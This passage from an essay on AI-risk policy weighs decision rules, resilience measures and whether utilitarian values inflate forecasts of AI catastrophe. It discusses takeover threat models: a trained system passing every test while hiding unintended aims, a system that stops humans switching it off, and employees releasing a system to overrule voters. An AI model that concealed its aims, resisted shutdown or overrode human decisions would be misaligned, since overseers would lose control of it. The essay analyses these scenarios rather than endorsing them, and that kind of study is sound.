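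In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether this is a sound way to make long-term policy. They ask whether it relies on probabilities that its users claim not to have. Reporting duties succeed over a wider range than having no rule, but the extra range, from 8% to 14%, matters only to a legislator who thinks the true chance might lie there. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a satisfactory option when they could look for the best one and still take robustness into account.

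They look to decision theory and voting theory for a justification. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.38%, 3% and 12%, and in a vote each approves every option that scores at least 60 by her own estimate. Reporting duties get three approvals, having no rule gets two and the moratorium gets none. The forecasters can therefore agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. But this method counts the forecasters equally, and a legislator who trusts one of them more will ask why.

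### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend that governments build resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, including harm nobody has predicted. They would protect whistleblowers, collect reports of accidents, help defenders use AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and require companies to be more open about their systems. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because they think such limits are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies.

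These measures are easy to justify in public. A hospital benefits from secure software whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent that has escaped from a test. The measures also meet Ball's demand that the danger be well defined before the state acts, and they produce evidence that could narrow the disagreement about larger risks.

People who think the risk is high reply that resilience helps only with disasters that leave someone to recover. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers must get the goals of a sufficiently powerful system right on the first critical try, because afterwards it won't let anyone switch it off or change it. If they are right, better accident reports may give no warning of the catastrophe, and a society that has spent years patching its software may still lose to a system that finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Narayanan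 and Kapoor's preference for mild measures partly depends on their forecast that AI won't escape human control so suddenly.

In the invented example, the case for reporting duties depends on the assumption that they cut the loss in the high-risk world from 400 points to 150. If they didn't reduce that loss at all, they would be worse than having no rule, because they would add a loss of five points in the low-risk world and gain nothing in the high-risk one. Even a small shortfall could change the choice for a legislature that wants to minimise its largest regret, since the moratorium does better by that standard once the loss under reporting duties exceeds 180 points. The legislature therefore needs to find out early whether the reports give enough warning to act on, and must already have the legal power to do more if they don't.

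## Whether utilitarian premises cause overconfidence

Some critics think people worried about AI are more confident than their evidence allows, and they often blame utilitarianism. They suspect that someone who believes trillions of lives depend on the next few decades will talk herself into a high probability of losing them. This could be a claim about logic, that utilitarian premises support high estimates, or about psychology, that people who hold those premises tend to drift towards high estimates without good reason.

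### Stakes and probabilities

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes but assigns no probabilities to them, so the claim that it logically leads to overconfidence is wrong. Higher stakes give people more reason to prepare for an outcome, but no more reason to expect it. A total utilitarian and a Catholic who have read the same evidence about AI can agree that the chance of extinction is 1% and disagree about how bad extinction would be.

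Large stakes do change how likely a danger has to be before people should act on it. In an expected-value calculation, the smallest reduction in risk that justifies a precaution is:

smallest worthwhile reduction = harm done by the precaution ÷ loss from the catastrophe

Suppose a safety rule does as much harm as 1,000 deaths. If extinction means 8.3 billion deaths, the rule has to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 8.3 million to offset that harm. If extinction also means the loss of 10¹⁴ future lives, a reduction of one in 100 billion is enough. Counting future people makes the required reduction about 12,000 times smaller, but it doesn't change the forecast of how much the rule would lower the risk.

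This can produce confidence that outsiders easily misread. A total utilitarian who thinks the rule would lower the risk by one in 10,000 would still recommend it if her estimate were ten million times too high. She can therefore be nearly certain that the government should act while thinking that catastrophe is very unlikely. Her certainty is justified only if she knows that the rule helps more than it harms and if she is right about total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism is at least as open to doubt as her forecast.

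Moral views can legitimately affect a person's p(doom) by determining what counts as doom. Two forecasters might agree that there is a 6% chance of AI systems replacing humanity, and that in half of those cases the systems would have good lives. A forecaster who regards any replacement as a catastrophe would give a p(doom) of 6%, while one who objects only to replacement by systems without good lives would give 3%, even though they expect the same events.

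High stakes can also tempt forecasters to inflate their estimates. A forecaster who thinks the risk of extinction is 1% might say 5% to be on the safe side, because extinction would be so terrible. Expected value reasoning doesn't justify the higher figure, because an analyst who then multiplies it by the number of lives at stake counts the stakes twice.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

If the highest estimates came from sums over future lives, the most confident pessimists should rely on those sums. Yudkowsky and Soares, probably the best known of these pessimists, call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard the arrival of superintelligence as "almost certain doom".

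Their case is about how companies make AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their central claim, which concerns a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but to make a language model they set up a structure with billions of adjustable numbers, which an algorithm changes little by little until the model's answers score well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can read them to find out what the finished system will do. The book describes such systems as "grown, not crafted", according to The Spectator, which interviewed Soares.

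Training rewards behaviour, and many aims could lead to the same good behaviour while a system is still weak. So a system could pass every test and still have aims its makers never intended. If it later became far more capable than people, it would pursue those aims at their expense.

This argument has no premise about future generations, so someone who expected an asteroid to destroy the Earth in 2100 regardless would have just as much reason to accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares may still be too confident in it, since developers could learn to inspect a system's aims, or training could produce aims close enough to the intended ones. If the argument has four steps, a person has to be almost 99% sure of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion. Their certainty is therefore open to criticism, but the criticism has to come from people who know about machine learning, and refuting utilitarianism would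 not help.

Yudkowsky's record is another reason for caution. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky started out trying to build AI and once welcomed the prospect of people living alongside superintelligence. His high hopes for the future evidently didn't make him a pessimist then.

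### One moral theory, several policies

Utilitarians who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety far ahead of speed assumed that a catastrophe would destroy all future value. An asteroid that killed everyone would do that, but after an AI takeover, the machines might settle the galaxy. If they were conscious and happy, a total utilitarian would value their happiness as much as ours. Some effective altruists conclude that the usual case for delaying AI depends on an attachment to the human species, which is not a utilitarian premise.

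The best reply is that nobody knows whether the machines would have good lives, or feel anything at all. Let *a* be the expected value of a future run by AI, as a fraction of the value of one run by humans. Preventing a takeover then preserves 1 − *a* of the human future. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the machines would feel nothing, a 30% chance that their future would be as good as ours and a 10% chance that it would be twice as good:

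*a* = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

Half of the future is still at stake, which is a lot if the future could hold 10²⁴ lives. But a small change in assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If there is even a 1% chance that the machines' future would be a thousand times better than ours, *a* is more than 10, and a total utilitarian should welcome the takeover. Someone who bases safety spending on a small chance of a vast human population can't easily ignore a small chance of a vast and blissful population of machines.

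Dan Hendrycks fears that utilitarians will follow this reasoning. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and he takes the danger seriously. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that conscious AI systems might get more pleasure from each watt than people do, and that a theory with no preference for any species would then imply that they should get the resources. He cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that leaves humans with 0.01% of resources, which he compares to living in a terrarium. Humans would still get about a billion stars, based on Bostrom's count for the local supercluster, if the AI systems kept to the compromise.

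Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If voters decided to keep people in charge of AI permanently, employees who thought this would deprive future AI systems of enormous happiness might release a system that could overrule the voters, and accept some risk that everyone dies.

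In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of his essay, effective altruists replied that their movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. One commenter argued that an AI system with arbitrary goals wouldn't maximise anyone's wellbeing, including its own. A utilitarian who wants a universe of happy machines therefore still has to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Another answered that a misaligned system might be very good at pursuing its own wellbeing. The economist Noah Smith raises the more basic difficulty of knowing what another being feels in his newsletter, Noahpinion. During a long period of emotional numbness after a depressive episode, he would shout as though angry while feeling calm. If behaviour is such a poor guide to feeling among humans, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a machine is happier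 than a person.

These are good reasons for a utilitarian not to gamble on replacement, but they only make the gamble uncertain and don't rule it out in principle. Critics have therefore accused the same theory of making extinction outweigh everything else and of making extinction acceptable. A total utilitarian's view of extinction should depend on whether anything valuable would survive us, which she can't learn from her theory.

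### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper changes the moral premise. He counts only people who already exist, and he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would find ways to reverse ageing. If everyone then had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance *x* that the machine kills everyone at once, building it immediately gives people more years on average than never building it if:

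(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

This limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. If people discounted later years at 3%, it would be about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers the case where developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. He finds the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow.

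Bostrom's two approaches can reach opposite conclusions from the same forecasts because they differ in whose lives count. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and waiting 20 years would cut that to 5%. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 1.24 billion in 20 years. Suppose also that superintelligence would have prevented them all. If only people alive today count, waiting saves 415 million lives in expectation but loses three times as many. If future lives also count, and there are 10¹⁴ of them, waiting saves about five trillion.

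The strongest reply to the 2026 calculation is that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Most parents would not accept a large chance of their children's deaths in return for a small chance of living to 1,400, and many people want humanity to continue after them. The calculation leaves out these wishes, so it doesn't represent the people it counts. Critics can also object that deaths from ageing would fall mostly on people who have had long lives, while extinction would kill children too. Bostrom partly answers this objection with versions of the model in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

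### Careers, colleagues and lost caveats

A person's commitments can distort her forecasts even if her moral theory gives her no reason to adjust those forecasts. Someone who left medicine to work on AI safety would probably not want to learn that the risk was a hundred times lower than she had thought. But a total utilitarian needs a high estimate less than most of her colleagues do. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, a 0.1% risk is enough to put AI safety ahead of malaria nets if future lives count, but not if only living people do. Someone who cares about people alive today and wants to justify choosing AI safety therefore has a stronger motive to exaggerate the risk.

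Others have motives to believe that the danger is small. Shariatmadari reminds his readers that they have "every incentive to disbelieve" a book that predicts their deaths.

Selection can make a field look biased even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 students study the same arguments and arrive at estimates that average 2%. If the 100 students with the highest estimates take jobs in AI safety, the average in the field might be 12%, even though no one changed their mind. A legislator who invites only specialists to testify would then hear a figure six times the average for all the students. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that something like this has happened. Such selection doesn't require utilitarianism, because it would happen just as easily if the students were attracted by the technical puzzles or by fear for their families.

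People who have joined may also defer to one another too much. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, described this around 2020 in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. A few years earlier, he recalled, many longtermists in effective altruism felt that the risk was very high and human-level AI would probably arrive soon. People wondered whether students should start doctorates in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. Average opinion then became less gloomy, but many of the arguments that changed people's minds were ones critics could have published a decade earlier.

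Garfinkel thought people had deferred too much, and had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. Such mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose each newcomer's own estimate of the risk is 5%, and she averages it with what she believes the leading expert's estimate to be. If the expert's estimate is actually 10%, she should arrive at 7.5%, but if rumour puts it at 50%, she arrives at 27.5%. The next newcomer then meets many people whose raised estimates seem to confirm the rumour.

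Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated, and a colleague who replied didn't recall such a shift. The colleague said that views differed enormously even within their own institute, but did remember people interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard thirdhand. The colleague recalled that everyone was once excited because "people at OpenAI" expected human-level AI soon, though nobody seemed to know which people or how soon. Another researcher said that Garfinkel's account matched his experience better.

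These recollections are good evidence of deference, but they give little reason to think utilitarianism caused it. If Garfinkel remembers correctly, longtermists became less worried without giving up longtermism. He had stopped finding the best-known argument for AI risk compelling but still considered AI safety a high priority. It is also unclear which period was mistaken, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Garfinkel wrote that if the later, calmer views were wrong, the community had still made a mistake, only more recently.

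Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms and maintains its beliefs by examining its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people in the field absorb moral convictions and claims to knowledge together. A student might join a reading group because she wants to do good, learn there how soon to expect dangerous AI, and find a job through the same contacts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built institutions outside universities escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

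Ahmed and colleagues show a plausible way for values and forecasts to spread together, but their study isn't designed to test whether the forecasts are too high. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers who study discrimination by AI systems. A student in that community could also learn values and forecasts from the same people who tell them about job openings.

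A paper's claim can also sound more certain in public argument, because readers drop the caveats. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is a good test because he states its limits clearly. In the online version, he warns that it leaves out factors important to an overall judgement. He writes in the abstract that he considers only existing people, but in the next sentence he writes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and anyone can quote that sentence alone. One reader predicted that people would do so and use the paper as general support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

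Some later accounts suggest the prediction was sound. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls it "a striking evolution in his thinking". But Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people must weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of catastrophe. In the paper, he worked out the consequences of a different premise, which a reader could easily mistake for a change of mind about the danger.

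### What divides the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute also studied the disagreement itself, by having 11 sceptics and 11 worried specialists work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

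The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed about much of the technology. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. But they disagreed about other facts and forecasts. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human and how well society would respond.

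The sceptics also thought the stakes were high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high. If the sceptics' 0.12% probability refers entirely to extinction, it still implies about ten million expected deaths at today's population. People can evidently regard a catastrophe as immensely bad and still think it very unlikely.

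The study can't settle whether moral beliefs had raised the worried group's estimates. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the group's members. Even if utilitarianism was common among them, so were shared friends, employers and reading, which could have raised their estimates instead. The institute's summary reports no measure of participants' moral theories. A later version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

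The institute did notice that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a guide to the future. Trust in such arguments might explain a link between utilitarianism and high estimates, if there is one. A person who follows an argument to a strange conclusion in ethics may do the same in forecasting. Utilitarians would then give higher estimates on average, but persuading them to give up utilitarianism wouldn't lower their estimates.

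Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a much larger body of evidence, 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. They had language models break down each guest's arguments about AI into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions, and looked for the premises at the root of each conflict:

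| Type of premise | Share of all premises in these arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Value judgements accounted for a smaller share of the disagreement than of the premises. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismisses the danger from AI, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

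People often leave their values unstated, so Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in missing premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. A harder problem is that the method covers only the reasons people give in public. If a guest's moral commitments had pushed up her forecast, the models would record a disagreement about forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views.

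None of these studies isolates utilitarian belief as a cause of high estimates, but an experiment could. In the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, asking people to think about long-term consequences more than doubled the share who considered extinction uniquely bad. A researcher could give half of a random sample the same prompt, then ask everyone how likely extinction is. If the prompted half gave higher probabilities, thinking about the stakes would be affecting their forecasts. A slower study could record students' moral views before they hear about AI risk and ask for their forecasts years later. It would also have to measure their taste for abstract argument, which might explain both their moral views and their forecasts.

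### Confident sceptics and accelerationists

People who are sure that AI won't destroy humanity should face the same questions about their evidence and motives. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects to the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI. He may be right about the companies, but their eccentricity isn't evidence that superintelligence is impossible. Calling it a fairy tale implies that its probability is close to zero, and that claim needs separate support.

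Koçak and colleagues set out the arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy in enough detail to compare them. Neither man's argument, as he gives it, justifies near-certainty. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail, and expects breakthroughs to spread so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Both are forecasts, and an assistant that filters messages would not protect anyone from an engineered disease. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. His argument combines eight premises, and if each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43%.

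Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, sometimes combine a forecast with a wish. AI Frontiers quotes Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, as predicting that "succession to AI is inevitable" and advising people not to resist it. Someone who would welcome the succession has a motive to think it inevitable, because then nobody could blame him for failing to prevent it. Hendrycks also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally better, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions of his profession, and they deserve the same scrutiny that Narayanan and Kapoor give to p(doom) estimates.

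Hendrycks is himself very confident about people he disagrees with. He writes that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AI systems would "almost certainly" choose the AI systems, and suggests that the American government might eventually block utilitarians' influence within AI companies. Much of his evidence about particular people consists of marriages, a shared house and past membership of effective altruism. A government could learn from this who knows whom, but very little about what any of them would do.

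Sceptics in industry and mainstream computer science have colleagues and funders too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that published Ahmed and colleagues' study. Burrell and Metcalf think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in computer science publications. If they are right, the same pressures could affect a computer scientist who tells a legislature not to worry.
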